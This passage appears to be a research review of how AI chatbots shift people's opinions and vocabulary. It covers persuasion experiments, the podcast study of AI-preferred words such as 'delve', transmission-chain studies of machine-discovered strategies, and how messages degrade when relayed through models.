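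The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra time to think may account for some of the shift. With only 50 people in each group, the estimates are rough. But an effect that lasts ten minutes can still matter to someone who accepts the job while the chat window is open. The short duration also makes timing important for anyone who repeats the experiment, since a questionnaire half an hour later might have missed the shift.

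### Information, personalisation and flattery

The best-supported explanation for the political results is that models supply a lot of information quickly. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling models to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the simple instruction. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

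The 2026 experiments tested this explanation by slowing the models down. Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over it, while the models wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. The models didn't follow instructions about length reliably, so the researchers set a new target each day:

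target = (E − p·M) / (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted, p is the share of conversations already collected, and M is the average length so far. For example, if they wanted 51 words and the first 40% of conversations had averaged 60, the next target would be 45 words. This method matched the humans on average, but it restricted length and speed together, so it can't show which of them gives models their advantage.

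The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. In the earlier experiments, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, telling a Llama model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. Falsehoods therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims.

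Personalisation made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions their age, gender and politics as well. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. None of the models had months of a user's private conversations to draw on, as a chatbot with memory might, so the result doesn't show how much difference that longer history could make.

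There is much less evidence on flattery. Slowing the models down reduced people's ratings of the models' arguments about twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the chat, which suggests that warmth was not the main cause. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that people who rated the model more favourably had not shifted reliably further. But being likeable is different from agreeing with the user, and an average can hide the effect of agreement, as it can when a model adapts to each user's politics. If a flattering model moved supporters of a policy 5 points up and an equal number of opponents 5 points down, the two sides would end up 10 points further apart with no change in the average. An experiment on flattery should therefore let the model respond to people's own opinions and measure how far each side moves.

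### Belief offloading

A person may also adopt a model's conclusion without weighing any argument for it. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) call this belief offloading, which they define as using an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, maintain, retrieve or revise a belief. It is a kind of cognitive offloading, as is saving passwords on a computer. A belief differs from a stored password because people reason from it, act on it and are accountable for it.

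They set three conditions. Uptake means that the person comes to hold the belief at least partly because of what the system wrote. Formation means that the person reasons from the belief or acts on it. Integration means that the belief lasts and guides the person in other situations. Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and she keeps shopping there. In time, other people see her as posh and she starts to see herself that way, although her own values might have led her to a cheaper shop.

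The example is not entirely convincing, because she at first takes a shopping habit from the chatbot. The definition is also inconsistent, since Guingrich and colleagues first require all three conditions, then allow that a belief meeting only the first two may already count. They report no experiment, so their paper doesn't show how common offloading is.

Their conditions are still useful for working out what an experiment has tested. Random assignment tests uptake for a group, but not for any one person in it. The donation experiment measured action, and follow-up surveys measure persistence. To separate offloading from persuasion by information, researchers could give some people only a model's verdict and others the verdict with its reasons. If people were only deferring to the model, both versions would persuade them equally well. In the political experiments, the number of claims mattered,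 which is evidence against pure deference. It isn't decisive, because people may take a long list of points as a sign that the speaker must be right.

### One model and a million people

Different people's influences on opinion largely cancel out across a population, but a single model's do not. As a hypothetical example, suppose a million people each talk to a different friend, and each conversation moves the person's opinion on some question by 2 points in a random direction. The average opinion would typically shift by 0.002 points, which is 2 divided by the square root of a million. If they all talked to one model that moved them 2 points in the same direction, the average would shift by 2 points, a thousand times as much.

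Real influences fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's moves, the typical shift in the average of N people is:

2 × √(1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N))

With a million people and a correlation of only 0.01, the shift is about 0.2 points, a hundred times the shift from independent conversations. Even a weak common influence therefore outweighs a great deal of random variation, so a survey of the whole population might detect an effect too small for any user to notice in their own beliefs.

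Competition between companies would reduce the correlation only if their models leaned in different directions. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, models from three rival companies moved people's values in nearly the same direction. The advice people wrote did not become more alike, so measuring only the similarity of their writing would have missed the shift in their values.

### Whether the results hold outside the experiments

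Participants in these studies were mostly paid volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Some of them may hurry, or give the answers they think the researchers want. In the first co-writing experiment, the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds leaned towards the assistant's side nearly twice as strongly as those of people who took four to six minutes, but the slower writers were clearly affected too. Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. In the 2025 political experiments, people could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so they were not simply trying to finish. No experiment of this kind includes people who would never volunteer to discuss politics with a stranger or a machine, so the effect on them is harder to know.

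A more serious limitation is that the effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from their three political experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants got a new chance to donate to Save the Children about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. Still, 1.9 points is a large effect to remain after so many months from one conversation of about 15 minutes, and people who were only trying to please the researchers probably wouldn't have kept it up that long.

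Many users talk to a chatbot repeatedly, which could offset the fading. Suppose someone has one conversation a month on the same subject, each adds 5 points, and 40% of the total shift remains by the next. The shift just after each conversation then approaches 5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 8.3 points. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, but people may run out of new arguments to hear or grow tired of the subject. None of these experiments tested repeated conversations in this way, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

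In these experiments, researchers also choose what people discuss. Elsewhere, people choose when to consult an AI, and they may do so mainly when they are unsure, and so easier to persuade, or when they already know what they want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot without being paid. But a writing assistant can reach people who wouldn't seek out such arguments, because its suggestions appear while they are doing something else.

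Researchers can study voluntary use with an encouragement design. They offer a free subscription to a random half of the volunteers, let everyone do as they like, and compare the average opinions of the two halves. Suppose the offer raises the share who use the chatbot from 20% to 50%, and the averages end up 0.6 points apart. Dividing 0.6 by 0.3, the increase in the share who use it, gives an average effect of 2 points among the people who used the chatbot because of the offer. The calculation fails if the offer changes opinions in some other way, for example by making people think better of the company. It also doesn't measure the effect on people who would have used the chatbot anyway, who are probably the heaviest users.

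## Detecting a model's influence on how people speak and write

Persuasion experiments measure how a conversation affects a volunteer, but they can't show how years of ordinary use have affected a population. Access to ChatGPT was not randomly assigned across countries, and people who never use a chatbot may still pick up its phrases from those who do. Some researchers therefore compare words instead of people. An AI-preferred word is one that a model uses much more often than people did before the model existed. If such words become more common in human speech after the model's release, and otherwise similar words do not, the model is a likely cause.

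*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of this kind. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development looked for AI-preferred words in recordings of people talking. Speech is better evidence of adoption than writing, because a writer can paste in a word without adopting it. The researchers analysed 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and, in an earlier version of the study, 771,591 podcast episodes. For the July 2026 version, they collected the podcasts again and kept 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation published between January 2017 and April 2026. The study is still a preprint and has not yet completed peer review.

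### Scoring the words

The Max Planck researchers chose which words to study by looking at how models edit text. They gathered texts that people had written before ChatGPT, including research abstracts, emails, student essays and Wikipedia articles, and asked OpenAI's models to polish, improve or clarify them. Both versions of a text have the same subject, so a word that appears far more often in the edited versions reflects the models' tendency to use it rather than the topic. An investigator who picked the words by ear would tend to choose ones she had already noticed becoming popular.

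For each word, the researchers counted the documents that contained it at least once, so that a single repetitive text could not distort the result. They turned each count into a share, adding 1 to the top and bottom so that a word with no appearances would not produce a share of zero:

p = (documents containing the word + 1) / (total documents + 1)

The word's score is the difference between its log-odds in the edited texts and in the human ones:

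score = ln(p_AI / (1 − p_AI)) − ln(p_human / (1 − p_human))

Suppose that "delve" appears in 1 of 999 human abstracts and in 99 of the 999 edited versions. The shares are then 0.002 and 0.1, and their log-odds are −6.21 and −2.20. The difference gives a score of about 4.0. Since e^4.0 is about 55, the odds of finding "delve" in an abstract are about 55 times as high after the model edits it. A score of 0 would mean the model uses the word as often as people do.

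The score varies with the model, the kind of text and the wording of the request. The researchers did not know the mix of these in real ChatGPT use, so they calculated each score 1,000 times with different random weights and took the median. For the main analysis they used only research abstracts and the three models available before GPT-4o. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4. "Underscore", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" were among the words that scored above 2.5, which means the editing raised their odds of appearing at least twelvefold.

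A search for "swift" in speech also finds mentions of Taylor Swift, a programming language, a banking network and a NASA telescope. To exclude these, the researchers had another language model, Qwen3, compare each use of a high-scoring word with the word's dictionary meanings.

### Building a comparison from other words

To estimate how often people would have said "delve" if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, the Max Planck researchers used the synthetic control method, which economists developed for events that happen only once. When California began a large campaign against smoking, for example, economists estimated its effect by comparing the state with a weighted average of other states whose cigarette sales had followed the same path beforehand. The speech study compares "delve" with a weighted average of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release.

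To build the comparison for "delve", the researchers started with words that the models neither favour nor avoid, and removed the 20 closest to "delve" in meaning. From the rest, they chose the 100 whose frequency had changed most like that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release. A program then found the weighted average of these 100 words that best matched the frequency of "delve" over that period, using weights that were never negative and added up to 1. Most of the words received almost no weight. The five with the largest weights were "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%).

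A word with an unrelated meaning, such as "Mars", can serve as a comparison for "delve" if the use of both words followed a similar pattern before ChatGPT's release and the model didn't affect the use of "Mars" afterwards. Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation* describes the comparison words as synonyms, such as "examine" and "explore", but comparing "delve" with synonyms could exaggerate the effect. If ChatGPT leads people to say "delve" where they used to say "explore", it also makes "explore" rarer, which widens the gap between the two words.

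The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the gap between a word's actual use and the use predicted by the weighted average after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was on average 44% above the prediction in months 13 to 18 after the release. For example, if the prediction was that "delve" would appear in 2.5% of episodes, it would have appeared in 3.6%.

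The researchers also wanted to rank thousands of words, so they summarised each word's gap by how quickly it grew. They expressed the gap in powers of ten and fitted a line that can bend at the release date:

gap = α + β₁t + β₂(t − T)

Here t is time in years, T is the release date, and the last term applies only after T. The key number is β₂, the change in the yearly slope. Growth of 25% a year corresponds to a slope of log₁₀(1.25), or about 0.10, and 50% to log₁₀(1.5), or about 0.18. If the 44% gap for "delve" had built up steadily from the release, its slope would have been a little over 0.12, or growth of about a third a year.

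### Testing for chance

A gap of 44% means little if ordinary words often differ that much from their comparisons. To check this, the researchers ran a placebo test, repeating the whole procedure for each of the 100 comparison words as if ChatGPT had affected that word. For each word, they divided the average squared gap after ChatGPT's release by the average squared gap before it. The ratio was about 4.2 for "delve" and smaller for all 100 placebo words.

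The p-value, which is roughly the probability of a result this extreme if ChatGPT had no effect, comes from a simple ranking:

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

In this formula, n is the number of placebo words and r is the number of them whose ratio is at least as large as that of "delve". With r = 0 and n = 100, p is 1/101, or just under 0.01. This is the lowest value possible with 100 placebo words, however much the use of "delve" changed. With 10 placebo words, the minimum would be 1/11, or about 0.09, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Reaching 0.001 would take at least 999 placebo words.

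This limit makes the test unsuitable for searching a whole vocabulary. The study covered 3,535 words, and about 35 of them would reach p = 0.01 by chance. The researchers therefore checked whether, across the whole vocabulary, the words the models favour most had also risen most. The average slope was 0.004 for all words, 0.013 for the 10% that the models favour most and 0.030 for the top 1% (36 words). When the researchers shuffled the slopes among the words 1,000 times, the average for the top 1% was almost never as high (p = 0.001).

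They also moved the supposed release date to each of 28 earlier months for which the following 18 months ended before ChatGPT existed. The average slope of the top 36 words stayed close to zero for these dates. It rose to 0.033 at the real date and was highest, at 0.042, for September 2023. The p-value of 0.034 is again about the lowest possible, 1/29. It somewhat overstates the evidence, because neighbouring 18-month periods share 17 months, which makes the 28 trials far from independent. But a general drift in vocabulary would have shown up at the earlier dates too.

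### Where the words rose

The results for "delve" vary considerably by subject. The p-values for the rise come from one-sided tests, which consider only increases, while those for the last period come from two-sided tests, which consider changes in either direction.

| Podcasts | Months 13–18 after release | p | November 2025 to April 2026 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | 0.010 | −15% | 0.248 |
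| Business | +31% | 0.040 | −30% | 0.069 |
| Education | +32% | 0.059 | −11% | 0.485 |
| Sport | −7% | 0.663 | −38% | 0.208 |
| Sample of all subjects | +9% | 0.218 | −35% | 0.050 |

Only the result for science and technology is strong. The result for business passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the 95% confidence interval for the rise extends down to zero. Education just misses the threshold, and sport shows no rise. Yakura and colleagues see signs that the change was reaching the general public, but an increase of 9%, with an interval from −15% to +32%, is too uncertain to establish that.

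Some news coverage overstated the study's findings. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* said people had begun using AI words "even on religious podcasts". The study's earlier version found no significant rise on those podcasts, and the new version leaves religion out because only 16% of the religious episodes in the earlier collection contained real dialogue.

Most of the other AI-preferred words moved in the same direction as "delve", but less. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts (13 clearly) and 8 became less common (2 clearly). Their average slope was 0.030, or about 7% of extra growth a year and 11% after 18 months. The researchers also report a typical peak of about 50% above the comparison, but that figure uses each word's highest point, so it is a poor measure of how much people's vocabulary changed on average.

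In the academic YouTube talks, "delve" again had the lowest possible p-value, and "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" rose significantly. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 conference presentations in machine learning, and found words such as "significant" becoming more common in both. However, academics often speak from prepared notes, which they may have written with a chatbot.

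Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), at Florida State University, reached a similar result on unscripted speech with a simpler method. Their paper, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compares 22.1 million words from conversational podcasts about science and technology from before and after ChatGPT's release. Words associated with AI became moderately but significantly more common, while a set of ordinary synonyms showed no consistent change. The synonyms help rule out a change of subject, which would probably have made "explore" more common along with "delve". This study has been peer reviewed, but its conclusion is more cautious, leaving open whether exposure to AI caused the shift or the language was changing anyway.

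### Other explanations

The speakers may have been reading aloud what a chatbot had written for them. To exclude scripted episodes, the Max Planck researchers kept only those with at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute extract. Three assistants who did not know the study's purpose also rated 399 episodes for signs of spontaneity such as hesitations, repetitions and corrections, and a program trained on their ratings judged the rest. The program was right about 90% of the time, so some scripted episodes probably remain.

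The use of "underscore" in podcasts also counts against the script explanation. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked 80 suspected AI words in articles from the scientific publisher MDPI. The share of articles containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025, the largest relative increase of any word family on the list. If podcasters were mainly reading AI-written text, "underscore" should have become much more common in podcasts too. Instead, it fell relative to its comparison in the 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The drop also shows that people do not adopt every word a model overuses. Listeners may find "underscore" too stiff to say in conversation.

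The six years of matching make it unlikely that the words as a group were already becoming more common and that the models had only picked up the trend from recent human writing. Before the release, the typical word's gap from its comparison changed by only 0.001 a year, compared with a change in slope of 0.015 afterwards. The test with earlier dates showed no similar acceleration.

The choice of words to track is harder to defend. *Have LLM-associated terms increased* shows how a list can go wrong, because ChatGPT itself proposed some of the 80 terms, and several of those, including "moreover" and "furthermore", became rarer. The Max Planck scores avoid this problem by relying on edited texts. However, Hiromu Yakura told Scientific American that the study began when he noticed himself saying "delve" more often, so that word was not chosen at random. The other 35 top-scoring words are therefore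 the better test, and excluding "delve" lowers the average slope only from 0.030 to 0.027.

Another objection is that some of those 35 words may have become more common partly because of the AI boom, and not only because people read AI output. Yakura and colleagues argue that AI-preferred words have no obvious connection to AI as a subject, unlike "GPU" and "python", which also became more common in this period. That is convincing for "meticulous" and "boast", but less so for "innovative" and "groundbreaking", two of the twelve words with the clearest changes, since people on technology podcasts might well use them to describe new AI products.

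Changes in transcription software can also look like changes in speech. The researchers saw a sudden increase in "um" in YouTube's transcripts from about May 2020, and suspected that YouTube had switched to software that writes such fillers down. They therefore transcribed every recording themselves with a single program, which gets about 5% of words wrong. Its errors should be about the same every year, so they are unlikely to create a jump in late 2022.

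The result for "delve" also holds when the method changes, although some versions weaken it. With different comparison words or weights, its p-value ranged from 0.010 to 0.091. The highest value came from the version with only ten comparison words, which could not produce a lower one. A few podcasts that use the word heavily don't explain the rise either. After the researchers removed the ten science and technology podcasts that used "delve" most, its rate still rose by a factor of about 1.5, the same as before.

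### Picking up words from a chatbot

The researchers couldn't tell from podcasts which speakers had used ChatGPT, so for the July 2026 version they added an experiment in which 496 people played a guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot described one of six pictures, and the player guessed which one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and never "cup", with the word chosen at random for each player. After each round, players described the picture aloud in their own words.

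During the game, players used a word 61% of the time when the chatbot used it and 17% of the time when the chatbot used the alternative. After three minutes of puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and the figures were still 58% and 23%. When asked at the end which of two words they preferred for a picture, players chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

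People adapt to each other's vocabulary in much the same way. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research in which speakers adjusted their vocabulary to a partner more strongly when they believed the partner was a computer. The experiment supports the podcast results by showing that a short chat is enough to change someone's choice of words, but it doesn't show a lasting habit. It took place in one sitting, and players believed their final descriptions were for someone who would play the same game later, which gave them a reason to keep using the game's vocabulary. The smaller preference for the chatbot's words in the last task may be closer to the effect that would remain after the session.

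### Why models overuse these words

The leading explanation for why language models overuse certain words is the ratings that people give during tuning, but the direct evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2025) identified 21 words whose rise in scientific abstracts was probably due to language models. They found no evidence that the models' design, the choice of algorithms or the training text caused the overuse.

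Juzek and Ward's comparisons between models were consistent with human feedback contributing to the overuse. In an exploratory online study, though, people seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words, so a single explanation based on raters' preferences may not fit all 21. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that later work on a Llama model tied the overuse to human feedback more directly. Juzek and Ward point out that companies disclose too little about how they develop their models for outsiders to settle the question.

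In Yakura and colleagues' scores, the same words stood out across the earlier OpenAI models, the three editing requests and many kinds of text. This suggests that the overuse comes from how OpenAI trained its models rather than from what users ask for. GPT-5 no longer overuses most of those words, so a company can change which words its models overuse, whether or not it intends to.

### How much writing now has AI help

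Researchers can also use the words that models overuse to estimate how much of a body of writing had AI help. This doesn't require judging individual documents, which detection programs do unreliably. Suppose that, based on earlier years, a word would be expected in 1% of this year's abstracts, but it appears in 6%. If nothing else made the word more popular, at least 5% of the abstracts were written with a model's help. The true share is probably higher, because models edit many abstracts without adding that word.

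*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an analysis that used excess words in this way on more than 15 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. The analysis found that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had passed through a language model. The review also cites a study of 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, which estimated that models had modified 22% of the content in computer science and 9% in mathematics. Another study estimated that models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at AI conferences. These numbers are not directly comparable, because some measure the share of documents that a model touched and others measure the share of text it changed.

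A Pew Research Center study published in August 2026 found traces of AI in 10% of the English-language web pages it sampled and in 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release, according to Geekweek Interia's *Czy AI zmieniła twoją mowę?*, a Polish news article. A trace of AI may mean only that someone had a chatbot tidy up a page they had written, so the article's summary overstates the finding when it describes the newer pages as the work of AI. Pew also found sharp increases in the use of particular words and phrases, according to Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026).

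*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words associated with AI had become more common in news writing across the languages it studied, while matched words without that association had not. Newsrooms may be using chatbots to write or translate, so this shows that AI is present in the text, but not whether it has changed how journalists talk. The Max Planck and Florida State results on speech cover only English.

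Estimates of AI assistance based on excess words become less reliable as people adopt the words themselves. In the MDPI articles, the share containing "enhance" rose from about 28% in 2021 to 65% in 2025. If AI assistance were the only reason, a model would have helped with at least 37% of the 2025 articles. But a researcher who has read "enhance" in many AI-edited papers may now write it without help, and her article would still count as AI-assisted. The same method could therefore overestimate AI assistance in 2026 even if it was accurate for 2023.

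### Words and beliefs

A podcaster can start saying "delve" without changing her mind about anything. Unlike a new opinion, which might contradict something she already believes, a synonym contradicts nothing, so how easily words spread is weak evidence of how easily beliefs do. Anderson and colleagues draw a parallel with the concern that models may shape people's moral views, but their study did not measure moral views.

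Some words carry opinions. If a model regularly wrote "militants" where people used to write "fighters", and people copied it, the change might affect how they thought about a war. Yakura similarly told Scientific American that the frequency of words can shape how people argue about a situation. "Delve" and "meticulous" carry no such judgement, so they are useful for detecting a model's influence, but their spread is poor evidence that the influence is harmful.

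Researchers could in principle build a synthetic control for an opinion, but they would need a survey question that pollsters had asked every month for years before the model's release, along with dozens of other questions on which the model takes no side. Few surveys have that much history. A change in opinion is also harder to attribute to a model, because news can shift opinions overnight but has little effect on how often people say "meticulous". Randomised experiments remain the stronger method for studying beliefs. Word counts are useful mainly for showing that people outside the laboratory absorb some of what they read from a model.

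### Why the signal is fading

The Max Planck researchers were lucky with their timing, because for about 18 months most people who used a chatbot used versions of one model, GPT-3.5, which had unusually strong preferences for certain words. When it edited abstracts from one preprint website, it raised the odds of "delve" appearing about 380-fold. GPT-4 Turbo raised them 100-fold and GPT-4o 40-fold. GPT-5 multiplied them by 0.7, which means it removes the word more often than it adds it.

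People also changed their behaviour, and the use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. By the winter of 2025–26 it was below its comparison in every group of podcasts, but the shortfall was distinguishable from chance only in the sample of all subjects, and barely so there. The decline began around when OpenAI made GPT-4o free and the press began to treat "delve" as a sign of AI writing, so the data cannot show whether people used the word less because they had stopped reading it or because they were avoiding it. Avoidance would itself be an effect of the model, but someone who compared only 2022 with 2026 would miss the earlier rise and conclude that ChatGPT had made "delve" less popular.

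"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more frequent than their comparisons. These words may have become part of speakers' usual vocabulary, or speakers may now be picking them up from one another, but frequency counts alone can't establish either explanation.

The comparison also becomes less reliable over time. The weighted average for "delve" is based on how the use of a handful of words changed between 2016 and 2022, and each year there is less reason to expect their use to keep changing together. ChatGPT may by now have affected the comparison words too. Several companies' models compete for users, so a new fashion in speech has more possible sources. The sociologist James Evans, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that word distributions would become harder to tell apart as models mature, and that researchers might have to look at sentence structure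 and how people present ideas.

Scoring new models as they appear would keep the method usable for longer. On the day each model is released, an investigator can have it edit a fixed collection of texts from before November 2022 and record which words it adds. These dated records would help rule out false matches, because a word that became more common in podcasts before any model favoured it cannot have come from a model. The investigator should also keep the word list private, since speakers started to drop "delve" around the time it became widely known as a sign of AI writing.

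## Testing whether people pass AI ideas on, and whether the ideas return to later models

A belief someone gets from a chatbot affects few other people until she passes it on, and researchers can't tell from word counts whether she does. To observe this directly, they arrange people in a known order and control what each person sees.

### Transmission chains

In a transmission chain, each participant sees what the previous one produced and then produces something for the next, as in the game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method to study how memories change as people retell them, according to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026). To test an AI's influence, researchers let only the first participants see its output. If the AI's ideas still appear several steps later, and don't appear in similar chains without an AI,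 people must have passed them on.

An early test of this kind found that an algorithm's influence soon disappeared. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) had 177 people plan routes through small networks in which every move gained or lost points. People tend to reject a route that includes a large loss, even if later gains would outweigh it. In half of the 1,600 chains of eight players, an algorithm with the opposite tendency went second. The next person scored higher as a result, but the gain was quickly lost further along the chain because people copied solutions less faithfully when these went against their own bias. Participants saw only their predecessor's solution, so they couldn't look for a better one to copy.

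### A strategy discovered by a machine

A larger experiment by an overlapping team let people choose whom to learn from, and this time the machine's influence often lasted. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) studied 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and all later players were human. The other 15 had no machines.

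Players made ten moves through a network, and each move changed their score by −50 to +400 points. Someone who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points, from ten moves worth 200 each. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 to reach the part of the network where moves were worth 400. The remaining seven moves then brought the total to 2,650. The machines were small programs that learned by trial and error. They found this strategy after about five minutes of training on 1,000 networks, while the first generation of people practised on six networks in the same time.

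Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched the chosen player solve a network, repeated the moves, and then tried the same network alone. After doing this four times, they solved new networks for the next generation to watch. No player saw the same network twice, so memorising a route did not help.

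| Outcome | 15 populations with machines | 15 populations without |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy still in use in the last generation | 9 | 1 |
| Strategy learned from machines but later lost | 6 | – |
| Strategy never found | 0 | 14 |
| Players in later generations who described it after learning from others | 39.8% | 1.9% |

Only one of the 600 people in the populations without machines discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. The benefit of starting with machines also lasted, though it may have shrunk. Populations that started with machines scored about 405 points more than the others in the first generation of learners and 229 points more (95% confidence interval 72 to 407) in the last.

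About 87% of learners chose the highest scorer they were offered. By the last generation, every player in the populations with machines had a chain of teachers leading back to a machine. This was true even in the six populations that had lost the strategy, so such a chain does not prove that the AI's idea survived. The written descriptions, such as one player's "Take a loss for the first three moves", are better evidence that people had understood the strategy. The next generation never saw these descriptions, and the strategy might have survived in more populations if players had been able to explain it.

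The researchers chose a task on which they expected a machine's discovery to last. They argue that, to last, a strategy must be hard for people to find, easy to learn and visibly better than the alternatives. The preprint *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes pilot tests in which people found simpler strategies without help and could not learn or pass on ones that needed long, exact sequences. Players also had an incentive to teach well, because their bonus depended partly on how their learners scored. The experiment therefore shows that people can preserve a machine's idea after the machine has gone, but not how often this happens.

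Most beliefs have no score. Someone deciding whether to believe a claim about a war, for example, usually can't see which of her friends has done best by believing it. This may matter a great deal, because in the preprint's computer simulation the machines had no lasting effect when learners chose their teachers at random. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, an earlier experiment with people alone, likewise found that choosing whom to learn from preserved rare discoveries over 12 generations.

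However, ideas can spread for reasons other than visible success. Guilbeault and colleagues cite transmission-chain experiments in which a less common version of something beat the more common one because it suited people's minds better. A word such as "meticulous" is very easy to copy, even though it brings no measurable advantage. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that large populations are less likely to lose complex ideas, so some ideas that died out among eight people might survive among millions.

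In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), Thomas Eisenmann, one of the researchers, says that machine discoveries people can understand may help them develop new skills instead of making them more dependent. The results support this claim for this task. The same process could preserve a harmful idea if the idea looked successful to the people choosing whom to copy.

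### What messages lose on the way

People increasingly pass ideas on through AI systems as well as directly. For example, one worker might ask a model to summarise a report, and a colleague might have another model shorten the summary. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) tested how such relays change a message. The researchers gave a text to the language model Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI. They then gave the output to a fresh copy of the model, and so on for 100 steps. They repeated each chain 100 times.

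The researchers tracked 26 facts and other details from a news article about renovating public libraries. On average, fewer than nine survived, and most of the others disappeared in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" were usually gone within a few steps. So a reader might learn that the project would go over budget without learning that this was one councillor's prediction.

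In another test, relaying made cautious claims firmer and extreme ones milder. The researchers wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale of certainty from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after relaying they all ended close to 4.4. A reader could no longer tell from the wording how sure the original writer had been.

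Minority views and weaker arguments also survived poorly. A text that presented three views of data privacy kept fewer than one of them on average (0.91). When several political arguments appeared together, the ones people usually find more persuasive survived better. Arguments for and against a policy survived about equally well. The relays therefore showed little political bias in this test, but they could still help an already persuasive idea crowd out the others.

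The researchers then showed either an original text or its relayed version to about 200 people for each type of content. Readers found the relayed versions more credible and polished but remembered fewer of the facts. Readers may therefore trust a message that no longer names its source, which makes it harder to trace where a belief came from. The experiment used only one model, and few real messages pass through 100 systems, but hedges disappeared quickly, which suggests that even a short chain matters.

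More of a text can survive when the task is different. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people and AI models took turns planning, writing and revising short stories. The models tended to keep and elaborate what they received, whereas people more often removed or transformed it. When a person supplied only the plan and AI did the rest, the stories remained more varied than those written entirely by AI. An idea introduced early may therefore survive many rounds of AI editing.

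### The reproduction number

How far an idea spreads among people depends on its reproduction number, R, a measure from epidemiology. Here, R is the average number of new people to whom each adopter passes the idea. None of these experiments estimated R for an AI-derived belief in everyday life, so the following numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose that a model directly convinces 10,000 people and R is 0.5. Those people convince 5,000 others, who convince 2,500 more, and so on. When R is below 1, the total is:

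total adopters = people convinced directly / (1 − R)

This gives 20,000 adopters in all. If R were 0.9, the total would be 100,000, nine-tenths of whom got the idea from other people rather than the model. If R were above 1, each round would be larger than the last, even without the model, until too few people remained who might accept the idea.

Switching the model off prevents it from convincing anyone else, but it doesn't change the minds of people who already hold the idea. If the latest round of adopters numbers 10,000 when the company switches it off, the number of new adopters per round falls below 100 after seven rounds if R is 0.5, and after 44 rounds if R is 0.9. If each round lasts a month, that is seven months or nearly four years. If R is above 1, a company that wants to stop the idea also has to change what people tell one another.

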